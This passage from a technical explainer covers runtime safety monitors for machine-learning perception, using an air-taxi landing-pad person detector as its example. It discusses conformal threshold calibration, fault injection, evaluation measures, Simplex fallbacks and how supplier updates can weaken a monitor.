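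These regions are calibrated in the same way as an alarm threshold, though they aren't alarms themselves. A threshold as far off as the sunlamp result would stop about nine in ten normal landings.

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains that a network makes larger errors on real images, so a threshold set from synthetic images is too low. This failure is silent because the prediction regions still have a plausible size and shape. An alarm threshold that is too low is easy to notice because the alarm keeps going off. For the air-taxi operator, the silent failure is a threshold that is too high because the simulator exaggerates blur or noise. The false-alarm rate will then look excellent while the monitor misses faults.

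Even a small gap between simulated and field behaviour can greatly weaken the guarantee. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. According to a theorem in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, a distance of ε can add up to about 2ε to the false-alarm rate when all the calibration runs have equal weight. A distance of 0.05 could therefore raise the guaranteed limit from 0.5 to 10.5 per cent. The actual rate may be much lower, but the operator couldn't prove that with its 40 field recordings, because a difference of that size could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

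When setting the threshold, the operator can also apply the weights p/q, which correct for how common each condition is in service. These weights don't help if the simulated grass looks unlike real grass.

### Recalibrating on field runs

The operator can correct the threshold without retraining the detector by repeating the four steps with real approaches, because the ranking argument holds for any score. A detector trained on poor simulations may still miss many faults, but it will raise false alarms at about the intended rate if its threshold is set from representative field runs.

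Spacecraft engineers can't easily do this because they have no labelled real images from orbit. The air-taxi operator can do it more easily because it can film as many landings as it can afford and only needs to know that each approach was nominal, not where every person stood.

The 40 recordings aren't enough for a target false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. Even with all of them used for calibration and none for training, the strictest available threshold would allow an average of one false alarm in 41 landings. The target requires at least 199 field runs, and preferably 1,000 or more. The monitor could collect them by recording piloted landings without being able to interrupt them. At 20 landings a day, 199 would take ten days and 2,000 more than three months. The longer period would also cover more kinds of weather, whereas 199 approaches to the same pad in one sunny fortnight would be a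 poor sample of a year's landings.

Someone has to check the recordings for faults, because with 199 runs a single unnoticed fault could set the threshold. The checker should judge each run without seeing its score, because removing runs just for scoring highly would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms.

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) combines a small real sample with synthetic data and gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how similar the two are, though the benefit is greatest when their scores are close. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends the idea to other statistical methods. Neither method can replace evidence about rare events. If the true false-alarm rate were 2 per cent, the operator would still have a 45 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms in 40 landings.

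A good threshold can also go out of date. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the surroundings shift the scores. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes a system that monitors pedestrian sensors for false data. Because the number of pedestrians changes with the seasons, the system keeps adjusting its target in response to the error rate it observes. An operator who copies this has to find out which alarms were false. If the operator counts every unexplained alarm as false, the threshold will rise as a lens slowly gets dirtier, and the monitor will treat the dirt as normal.

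### Accumulating evidence over several frames

Taking the highest score from each approach means that one strange frame can trigger an alarm, while a long series of slightly unusual frames may not. Cai and Koutsoukos deal with this by accumulating evidence before raising an alarm.

They first convert each score into a p-value, the proportion of calibration scores that are at least as high. A frame that scores higher than 99 per cent of the calibration frames has a p-value of 0.01. They then combine N p-values into a quantity called a martingale:

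M = ∫ ∏ ε pᵢ^(ε − 1) dε, with ε running from 0 to 1

If ε is fixed at 0.5, for example, each p-value multiplies M by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Ten frames at 0.01 multiply M by nearly 10 million, but one frame at 0.01 and nine at 0.5 multiply it by only about 0.2. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be for nominal data, each factor averages exactly 1, so M does not grow on average. The formula averages over all values of ε, so the engineer does not have to choose one.

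Correlated frames undermine this reasoning. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that over a long sequence of correlated inputs M keeps growing even when nothing is wrong. The deep SVDD version of the detector therefore uses only a short window of recent frames, such as the last ten. The VAE version gets its N p-values from several reconstructions of one frame, and then adds up the evidence over time with a cumulative sum:

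Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ − δ)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. It subtracts the constant δ from S at every frame, so S stays near zero unless log M repeatedly exceeds δ. One tested setting was δ = 6 and τ = 156. If S starts at zero and a fault holds log M at 20, S rises by 14 per frame and passes the threshold on the 12th frame.

In the braking tests, the rain stayed within the training range in 108 episodes and exceeded it in 92. The table shows the results for various settings and for real driving images.

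| Test | False alarms | Missed detections | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated braking, 20 frames a second | 0 to 2 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 12 to 24 frames (0.6 to 1.2 seconds) |
| Real driving images, 7 frames a second | 0 of 50 | 0 or 1 of 50 | 10 to 16 frames (1.4 to 2.3 seconds) |

The false-alarm figures are optimistic. In the braking case, the researchers chose δ and τ by searching for settings that gave few false alarms and short delays on the same 200 episodes that produced the figures. Even without that search, seeing no false alarms in 108 nominal episodes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7 per cent. These episodes last about 7 seconds each, so together they cover only 13 minutes of driving.

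The cumulative sum seems to matter more than the martingale. Without the cumulative sum, the VAE's values of M for normal and abnormal frames overlapped by about 32 per cent, which would have caused many false alarms. In Cai and colleagues' earlier experiments on single images, the martingale separated normal from abnormal examples no better than a simple average of the reconstruction errors.

The aircraft keeps descending while the detector gathers evidence. On the approach to the landing pad, a 20-frame delay lasts 2 seconds, in which the aircraft descends 6 metres. If it must break off the landing above 25 metres, the alarm would come too late for a fault that begins below 31 metres.

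The operator can still use conformal calibration to choose τ, by taking the maximum of S over each calibration approach and ranking these maxima as before. The p-values should come from a separate set of runs, because otherwise the calibration approaches would be compared partly with themselves. The resulting rate applies to whole approaches, even though the frames within each approach are correlated.

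### No guarantee against missed detections

Conformal calibration limits the rate of false alarms but does not limit the rate of missed detections. A detector that gave each approach a random score, without using the camera, would still meet the 0.5 per cent false-alarm target, but it would catch only 0.5 per cent of the abnormal approaches.

Ward and colleagues applied the same calibration to several scores for a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre, with a target false-alarm rate of 15 per cent. The best score, which measured a predictive model's uncertainty, caught 95 per cent of the failures. An autoencoder's reconstruction error caught 46 per cent, and a measure of how smoothly the robot moved caught 25 per cent, about the same as random scores. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only nine failures and seven nominal runs for each calibration, but the differences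 are large enough to matter.

The operator would need examples of failures to guarantee detection. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) calibrates a monitor to trigger with high probability when a perception system makes a serious error. The calibration requires recordings labelled with the correct outputs. The air-taxi operator could use the component errors it set aside while filtering its simulations, but the guarantee would cover only errors like those, under conditions like the simulated ones.

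### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that catches most faults can raise mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is abnormal, the monitor catches 90 per cent of those, and the false-alarm rate is 0.5 per cent. In 100,000 approaches, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 abnormal approaches | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 nominal approaches | about 500 | about 99,400 |

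Only 90 of about 590 alarms, or 15 per cent, are real. With 100 landings a day, crews would see an alarm roughly every other day but a real one about every 11 days.

People who keep seeing false alarms tend to respond more slowly, look for reasons to dismiss the next one, or switch the system off. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Yet an alarm still raises the probability of an abnormal approach from 0.1 to 15 per cent, which is ample reason to break off a landing when the aircraft has enough battery to try again. The operator should tell crews to expect five or six false alarms for each real one, so that they don't think the monitor is broken.

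The operator could also raise the threshold. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent, which requires at least 1,110 calibration runs. Both figures assume that the monitor still catches 90 per cent of abnormal approaches, but it will probably miss more of them at a higher threshold. Failing to detect a person on a landing pad is far worse than having to make a second landing attempt, so the operator may have to accept that most alarms are false.

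## Testing the monitor before use

A calibrated threshold limits how often the monitor stops normal landings, but the air-taxi operator still doesn't know how many faults the monitor will catch. Real faults are too rare to wait for, so engineers create faults on purpose, a practice called fault injection.

### Making abnormal test cases

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers build such tests. It distinguishes sensor failures from changes in the surroundings, such as fog or nightfall, and from objects that fit none of the component's categories. The operator of a sealed component should also corrupt its outputs, because the component can make mistakes even on a good image.

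| Test cases | Examples for the landing pad | What the operator alters |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor faults | Frozen frame, shifted rows of pixels, missing colour channel | The camera frame |
| Degraded images | Haze, blur, glare, dirt on the lens | The camera frame |
| Conditions outside the ODD | Snow, darkness, a height of 80 metres | The simulated scene |
| Corrupted outputs | Deleted box, invented box, box in the wrong place, output from two seconds ago | The component's recorded output |

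In the first three cases, the operator has to run the component on the altered frames, because it may still process them correctly. In the last case, the output is certainly wrong, but the operator has to guess how the component would fail. The real errors that the operator set aside while filtering its simulations are useful here because they involve no guesswork.

Many image faults need only a short formula. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, add haze by mixing each pixel's colour x with a haze colour C:

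x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

The strength ε runs from 0 for a clear image to 1 for a blank one. It should fall as the aircraft descends, because the camera looks through less haze. In even haze, ε = 1 − e^(−βh), where h is the height and β is the density of the haze. If ε is 0.5 at 50 metres, it should be about 0.24 at 20 metres. A test that kept ε at 0.5 would simulate haze that thickens during the descent, and the monitor might react to the thickening rather than to the haze itself.

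The faults should range from barely visible to severe, but stay realistic. Vardal and colleagues looked at their altered images and then reduced the maximum haze strength to 0.8 and the maximum blur strength to 0.6.

The timing of the fault also matters. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes a simulated lunar lander, starts each fault a third of the way through the run, so every run contains both normal and abnormal behaviour. The air-taxi operator could start its faults at random moments and count any alarm before the fault as false. It should also count late alarms as misses. If the aircraft has to break off above 25 metres, an alarm after the 83rd of the 100 frames is too late.

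### Holding back whole fault types

Suppose the operator's detector adds up three weighted measurements of how far a frame departs from normal sharpness, noise and colour. The operator chooses the weights that work best on blurred and noisy runs. The colour measurement doesn't help detect either fault and causes a few false alarms, so its best weight is zero. The tuned detector might then catch 98 per cent of new blurred and noisy runs but miss almost every run in which a colour channel fails.

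Setting aside some of the blurred runs for testing wouldn't reveal this weakness. The operator has to keep back whole types of fault.

Published comparisons show how much a detector's performance can vary between faults. In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) tested 19 monitors on a network that reads handwritten digits. The table shows how well three of these monitors separated altered digits from normal ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

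| Alteration | GradNorm (needs the network's internals) | Mahalanobis distance (needs the internals) | Softmax confidence (needs only the outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Higher contrast | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Inverted colours | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Rotation | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

GradNorm was the best of the 19 monitors on noise, but it rated almost every inverted digit as more normal than the genuine ones. An engineer who tested only with noise would have chosen it. An average over several faults can hide such a failure. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the average scores of seven detectors over nine faults ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, but an operator would need the results for each fault to see which ones each detector missed.

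If the air-taxi operator has a list of 12 fault types, it could use seven to develop the detector and keep five for the final test. Similar types, such as two kinds of blur, should stay in the same group. If the operator changes the detector because of the final results, those five types are no longer new to it, and the next final test will need different ones.

Picking the best of many detector versions also inflates the measured detection rate, even when the test faults are well chosen. Suppose the operator tries 20 versions on the same 50 fault runs, and each version would catch 80 per cent of such faults in the long run. If their results vary independently, the best version will catch about 90 per cent by luck. The effect is smaller when versions miss the same runs, as versions of one detector tend to do, but the operator still needs fresh runs to measure the chosen version's true rate.

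A detector can still train on some known faults. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that training with a varied collection of abnormal examples improved detection of anomalies that weren't in the collection. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a similar experiment that used a separate set of abnormal photographs for testing. Training with abnormal images that closely resembled the normal ones helped most, and training with pictures of house numbers helped least. The air-taxi operator could therefore train on some subtle faults, provided the final test uses different types of fault.

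### Rejecting errors or unfamiliar inputs

The operator also has to decide whether to credit the monitor for every altered frame it rejects or only for rejecting the component's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for the latter in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. An unfamiliar input is at best a rough sign of an error. The component may handle it correctly, and rejecting it then makes the system less available for no benefit. The component may also be wrong about a familiar input, and a monitor that looks only for unfamiliarity will miss that error.

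The researchers add that nobody can say exactly when an input becomes out-of-distribution. In one example, they brightened photographs until a classifier's accuracy fell by about 13 per cent, but it still labelled more than 80 per cent of them correctly. People can disagree about whether those photographs are out-of-distribution, but they can check whether the classifier labelled each one correctly.

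Guérin and colleagues paired each of three ordinary image sets with nine abnormal ones. Three of the nine contained new kinds of object, three had changes in brightness, blur or pixel size, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to fool a network. Running each pairing on two networks made 54 tests. The researchers knew which images were abnormal, so they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which rejected every abnormal image and accepted every ordinary one.

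In most cases, even this perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It did best on new kinds of object, which the network can never label correctly, and worse on the altered images and attacks. Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors by both standards, and the rankings differed. One monitor, which stores the range of values inside the network, caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at recognising unfamiliar images.

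The argument also applies to training. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, yet engineers usually treat all the training images as normal when they fit a monitor. Guérin and colleagues left out the misclassified images when they fitted the monitor that stores ranges. On average, the share of errors it caught rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while the share of its rejections that were errors stayed at 0.68. The gain was small, but consistent enough over the 54 tests that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A buyer couldn't repeat the experiment without the training data and the network's internals, but the result supports removing the component's mistakes from the simulated nominal set.

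The runway study by Dario and colleagues shows how a monitor can recognise a fault but miss the errors the fault causes. In their experiment with artificial faults, they applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The table gives some results for their image-property monitor, converted into shares of the network's errors and of its correct results.

| Corruption | Images on which the network was wrong | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
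|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Mild defocus | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Medium defocus | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Severe frosted blur | 41% | 70% | 73% |

In each row, the monitor rejected correct results about as often as errors. It could often detect that an image was foggy or blurred, but it couldn't identify which foggy images the network would get wrong. In severe fog it caught 96 per cent of the errors, but it also rejected nearly everything else. On uncorrupted images, the monitor that read the network's internals had rejected errors more often than correct results, but with mild noise it caught only 12 per cent of the errors and rejected 17 per cent of the correct results.

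Dario and colleagues defend heavy rejection of corrupted images as a precaution, which they consider acceptable because such images should be rare. A buyer has another reason for caution because it has less evidence that the component will keep coping with a fault. The defence is weak if the fault is common. A pad that is hazy every other morning needs a component that works in haze, because a monitor that rejects all hazy images would close the pad on those mornings.

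### Monitors trained on degraded data

Vardal and colleagues train a monitor to predict how well the component will perform in the current conditions. In their experiment, the component was a classifier from their earlier work that reads speed-limit signs and is right on 98 per cent of clear images.

They took 4,110 photographs of signs and applied every combination of five haze levels and five blur levels, with no haze and no blur counted as levels. This produced 25 sets of images, 102,750 images in all. They ran the classifier on each set and labelled every image in the set according to the classifier's accuracy on that set.

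| Classifier's accuracy on the set | Vehicle's response | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limit the top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Stop or hand over to a person | 3 |

A second neural network learned to predict the label from an image and was right for 92 per cent of the test images. A monitor that always predicted normal driving would have been right for 60 per cent.

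This method suits a buyer because it only requires running the component on images with known answers. The air-taxi operator could use simulated frames and set the accuracy limits from its own hazard analysis. Its monitor would then reject hazy frames only when the haze is strong enough to make the person detector fail, which the image-property monitor couldn't do.

The 92 per cent figure doesn't show how the monitor would respond to a new fault, such as a cracked lens, because the training and test images had the same combinations of haze and blur. The researchers also split the images at random, so altered copies of one photograph could appear in both the training and test data. Dario and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping all the images of each runway together when they divided their training data. Each label also applies to a whole set of images, so if the classifier is 75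 per cent accurate on a set, the monitor learns to classify every image in it as safe, including the quarter that the classifier gets wrong.

### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Some of the component's errors are harmless, and some alarms come too late to help. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore measure what happens to the whole system. They give each test case a safety score S and a mission score M, and average three differences over all the cases:

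- **Safety gain** = S with the monitor − S with the component alone
- **Residual hazard** = S with a perfect component − S with the monitor
- **Availability cost** = M with the component alone − M with the monitor

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard that the component would cause on its own.

Suppose the air-taxi operator simulates 1,000 approaches, many of them with injected faults. The aircraft always breaks off the landing if there is an alarm or a person is detected.

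| Simulated approaches | Alarm in time | No alarm in time |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pad, component returns no box | 60 | 700 |
| Person on the pad, component finds them | 40 | 110 |
| Person on the pad, component misses them | 63 | 27 |

Let S be 0 if the aircraft lands on someone and 1 otherwise. With the component alone, the aircraft would land on someone in 90 of 1,000 approaches. The monitor prevents 63 of these landings, so the average of S rises by 0.063, which is the safety gain. The other 27 give a residual hazard of 0.027. Let M be 1 if the aircraft lands on a clear pad and 0 otherwise. The monitor reduces landings on a clear pad from 760 to 700, so the average of M falls by 0.06, which is the availability cost.

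Counting every alarm on a correct output as a loss would have put the loss at 0.1, but in 40 of those approaches the aircraft would have broken off anyway because the component had found someone. All three measures also depend on the mix of test cases. Faults are far more common in the tests than in service, so the operator has to reweight the results before using them as a forecast.

Guerin and colleagues tried the measures on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars while one of 12 kinds of image fault affects the camera. The monitor stops the car if the contrast is too low or if a box appears too suddenly to be plausible. The researchers scored 53 runs in two ways.

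| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little downside by the first standard, but by the second it prevented only half of the collisions and reduced availability by 80 per cent. The loss of availability is partly due to the set-up, because one alarm stopped the car for good and ended the run. An engineer who saw only the first row would still have badly misjudged the monitor.

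The same paper reports a similar contrast for drones that have to choose an emergency landing spot. The monitor examined each candidate spot more closely and rejected those that seemed unsafe. The safety gain was 0.805 when scored on individual candidates, but only 0.108 when scored on where the drone finally landed, and the residual hazard in that case was 0.212. Rejecting a good spot can itself be dangerous because, if there is no other, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is. An operator with only a few pads in range has the same problem, so it should simulate complete flights, including what the aircraft does after an alarm.

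### The nuclear plant simulator study

Researchers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have carried out much of the procedure, from simulated nominal data to a test with a new fault. Their monitor watches water pumps, not an AI component. Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, used a simulator built for training the operators of a boiling water reactor:

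1. They ran the simulated reactor at full power for about four hours and recorded 46 quantities every second, which gave 14,878 readings of each.
2. They chose seven quantities by expert judgement. These were the reactor's power and, for each of two recirculation pumps, the flow rate and the pressures at the upper and lower seals.
3. They trained an autoencoder on short overlapping stretches of these readings, trying lengths of 10, 15 and 20 seconds. Its anomaly score was the average squared reconstruction error.
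4. They set the threshold at the highest score in the training data. This caused false alarms on nominal data, so they doubled it.
5. They tested the detector on 27 one-hour runs with injected malfunctions.

The six malfunctions were a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure in each of the two pumps, with severities from 0.1 to 50 per cent. The detector caught the malfunction in all 27 runs, after 7.4 seconds on average, although the slowest 5 per cent of detections took more than 42.5 seconds. A second network, trained on examples of the six malfunctions, then correctly identified the malfunction every time.

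The researchers next simulated a seventh malfunction, a leak in a heat exchanger tube, which the detector couldn't distinguish from normal operation. They concluded that the seven chosen quantities didn't reflect the leak. Nobody had chosen them with a leak in mind, and more training data of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

The 27 successes came in easy conditions. The simulated readings lacked the noise of a real plant, the malfunctions began instantly, and the reactor always ran at full power. The researchers didn't test the detector on data from a real plant, and they give no false-alarm rate for the doubled threshold.

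The detection rate and delay can't be carried over to an AI component, because a pump at full power produces steady readings, whereas a person detector's outputs change with every scene. The order of work and the danger of choosing signals to suit a list of known faults still apply. An operator who sets the threshold from training scores instead of separate calibration runs should also expect the same false alarms.

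### How many fault runs are enough

Suppose the air-taxi operator injects faults into 300 runs and the monitor catches all of them. If the monitor really misses a proportion p of such faults, the chance of catching 300 in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The operator can find the largest plausible p by setting this chance to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The result supports a miss rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper limit.

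| Fault runs without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 27 pump runs would therefore be compatible with a miss rate of about one in ten, even if they were a random sample of the six malfunctions. One miss in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and the operator would then need 473 runs in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

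The runs have to be independent, so 300 frames from three approaches don't count as 300 runs. The limit also applies only to faults drawn in the same way as those 300. If the operator injected ten types of fault 30 times each, the limit is 1 per cent for an equal mix of the ten, but 9.5 per cent for any one type. If most of the injected faults were severe and most real ones are mild, the true miss rate could be much higher than 1 per cent.

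When testing the monitor on new types of fault, the number of types matters more than the number of runs. Suppose the monitor catches every run of the five types the operator held back. Even if those five were a random sample of the types that could occur in service, the monitor could still miss up to 45 per cent of types, at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45). And they aren't a random sample, because the operator could only hold back faults that somebody had thought of.

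## Responding to alarms and handling supplier updates

In the fault tests, an alarm counted as late if the aircraft was already below 25 metres. That limit depends on what the aircraft does after the alarm, and the air-taxi operator can choose from several responses.

The mildest response is to reject one output and wait for the next frame. This suits a single corrupted frame and delays the software by only 0.1 seconds. The software has to record the rejected frame as "unknown", because an output with its boxes removed looks the same as the output for an empty pad. The operator should also limit how many frames in a row the software may reject, because after ten the aircraft has descended 3 metres without a usable view of the pad.

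A simpler system could take over instead, such as a laser scanner that checks whether anything taller than 30 centimetres is on the pad, without identifying whether it is a person. The scanner would turn the aircraft away even for a forgotten suitcase, but it doesn't need a learned model.

Stopping works well for the freight-yard tractor, which can brake and wait. An aircraft can hover or climb away, but only while its battery lasts.

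Finally, the system can hand over to a remote pilot, who may understand a scene that the software can't handle. In a report for ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, Adelard asks whether people in this position will have the time, experience and knowledge to recognise a wrong output. On a landing approach, time is likely to be the scarcest of the three.

### How late an alarm may come

The lowest height at which an alarm is still useful is

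h = vt + v²/(2a) + c

Here v is the descent speed, t is the time between the alarm and the start of braking, a is the deceleration, and c is the clearance the aircraft must keep above the pad to protect people there from the rotors and their downwash. The aircraft descends 30 metres in 10 seconds, so v is 3 metres per second. Suppose a is 1 metre per second squared and c is 5 metres. Braking then takes 4.5 metres.

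| Response | Time before braking starts | Lowest height for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic climb | 0.5 seconds | 11 metres |
| Laser scanner checks the pad, then automatic climb if it isn't clear | 1.5 seconds | 14 metres |
| Remote pilot takes over | 5 seconds | 24.5 metres |

The 25-metre limit therefore suits an operator that relies on a pilot. If the climb is automatic, an alarm at any point in the monitored approach, which ends at 20 metres, would come early enough.

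An alarm at 30 metres leaves room for all three responses. The aircraft would stop descending at 24 metres with an automatic climb and at 10.5 metres with a pilot. If the operator kept the monitor running all the way down at the same speed, an alarm at 5 metres would come 1.7 seconds before touchdown, too late for the pilot to act. The automatic climb would also fail, because the aircraft needs 6 metres to stop descending, and it would reach the pad at about 1.4 metres per second. Slowing to 1 metre per second near the ground would reduce the stopping distance to 1 metre, but each landing would take longer and use more battery.

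These heights count from the alarm, so the operator has to add the distance the aircraft descends while the detector gathers evidence.

The operator also needs a rule for second attempts. If dirt on the lens caused the first alarm, it will probably cause another. The operator could allow one more approach before diverting to another pad, and keep enough battery in reserve for the second approach and the diversion.

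### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a standard design for handing control to a fallback. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't have to do the same job. For example, the air taxi's fallback doesn't have to find people if it can climb away safely. According to *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), researchers have also extended Simplex to controllers whose internals are unknown, so the design can suit a sealed product.

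The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways to do this for systems with neural networks.

In their first system, a network balances a pole on the end of a rotating arm. The system's state x consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The researchers used a model of the pendulum to estimate the states from which the simple controller can bring the pole back upright:

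xᵀPx < 1

The matrix P defines the shape of this safe region. The monitor checks the state every 2 milliseconds and switches to the simple controller when the value reaches 1. It gives control back to the network only when the value falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. It also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. The slowest of 10,000 control cycles took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond limit.

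When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then took over again. Strictly, the monitor should check the predicted next state, because a single bad command could push the pole beyond recovery. The researchers left out this check because computing time was limited and their estimate of the safe region was cautious, and they never saw the problem in their experiments.

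Their second system was a small rover driving along a 20-metre corridor. The monitor used distances from a laser scanner to define three zones around the rover. It limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle was in the outer zone and 1 metre per second when one was in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, the monitor stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop.

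When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed several times, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop.

These experiments show that the switching works, but they don't provide a failure rate. The rover's network and monitor also used the same laser scanner, so one sensor fault could have corrupted the input to both. However, the design isolates the network from the safety functions by running them in separate virtual machines on one computer. The network can't command the motors directly, which would be a useful precaution with an off-the-shelf component.

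Neither system used an anomaly detector to trigger the switch, and Nesti and colleagues leave that option for future work. Their pendulum monitor instead checks whether the fallback can still recover. An anomaly score can show that a frame is unusual, but not whether the aircraft has enough height to climb away. The operator should therefore use the detector as an additional trigger and keep separate fixed limits based on height and speed.

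*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer meant to reduce unnecessary stops. When this layer rejects an action, it first sends the safety limits to the AI layer and requests a new action. It overrides the AI only if the new action also breaks the limits. This requires a planner that accepts such limits, and the driving model in the paper's main tests did not. A sealed person detector wouldn't either, although the air taxi's flight planner might.

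The safety proof by Bansal and colleagues assumes that the system starts in a state with a safe action available, and that each safe action leads to another such state. An aircraft 5 metres above someone's head and descending at 3 metres per second is not in such a state. They also show that the safety layer shouldn't use the output of any function that feeds the component it protects. If one program cleaned up the camera images for both the person detector and a camera-based fallback, a fault in that program could make both fail.

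### How a better component can weaken the monitor

A supplier's update can change what counts as a normal output. Suppose the old person detector gave standing people a confidence of about 0.9, and the new one gives them 0.7 but finds more of them. A monitor trained on the old outputs might stop many safe landings, which the operator would soon notice.

A loss of detection is harder to notice. In the operator's 1,000 simulated approaches, the component missed someone on the pad 90 times and the monitor caught 63 of those misses, leaving 27 uncaught. Suppose an update halves the misses to 45, mainly by coping better with blurred images. The monitor was good at spotting blur, so many of the misses it used to catch no longer occur, and it catches only 15 of the remaining 45. That leaves 30 uncaught, so the complete system is slightly less safe even though the component is much better.

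Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found this effect in a driving simulator. The researchers, from the University of Florence and City, University of London, saved a neural network that drives a car at five stages of its training. Its monitor, which didn't use machine learning, tracked objects with a laser scanner and braked to avoid a crash. The experiment had three steps:

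1. Each version of the network drove 2,400 trips without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. The trips combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds.
2. The researchers replayed the recorded actions with the monitor switched on, but allowed it to brake only in the last 2 seconds before a crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so much that it never met the hazard.
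3. They calculated the monitor's coverage, the share of crashes it prevented.

The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per kilometre with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
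| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version was safer on its own at every traffic level, but more dangerous with the monitor. With twice as many vehicles, it caused 26 per cent fewer crashes without the monitor but 18 per cent more with it. An engineer who assumed that coverage hadn't changed since the second version would have underestimated the fifth version's average crash rate by 39 per cent.

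Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to handle many of the situations where the monitor used to help. Fewer hazards remained, but a larger share of them were too hard for the monitor.

More training didn't always make the complete car worse, since the fifth version with the monitor was still safer than the first. The cars were also unrealistically dangerous, and the monitor could only prevent crashes, whereas sudden braking on a real road might cause them. The researchers therefore say the result proves that the effect can happen, but they don't estimate how common it is. They conclude that engineers should test the component and monitor together after every change.

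Monitors that read a model's internal values can also deteriorate after an update. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) scores how well such monitors separate good cases from bad ones, where 1 is again a perfect score. In one comparison, scores fell by about 0.08 for monitors applied to the model's responses and 0.03 for those applied to prompts.

### Testing an update

Adelard's report for ONR warns that changing a learned component's data, structure or training can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change. Engineers can't limit their retesting to the affected part, as they often can with conventional software. The air-taxi operator should keep the old version in service while it works through these steps:

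1. Run both versions on the stored simulated nominal frames and compare what they find.
2. Score the new outputs with the existing anomaly detector and compare the scores with the old ones.
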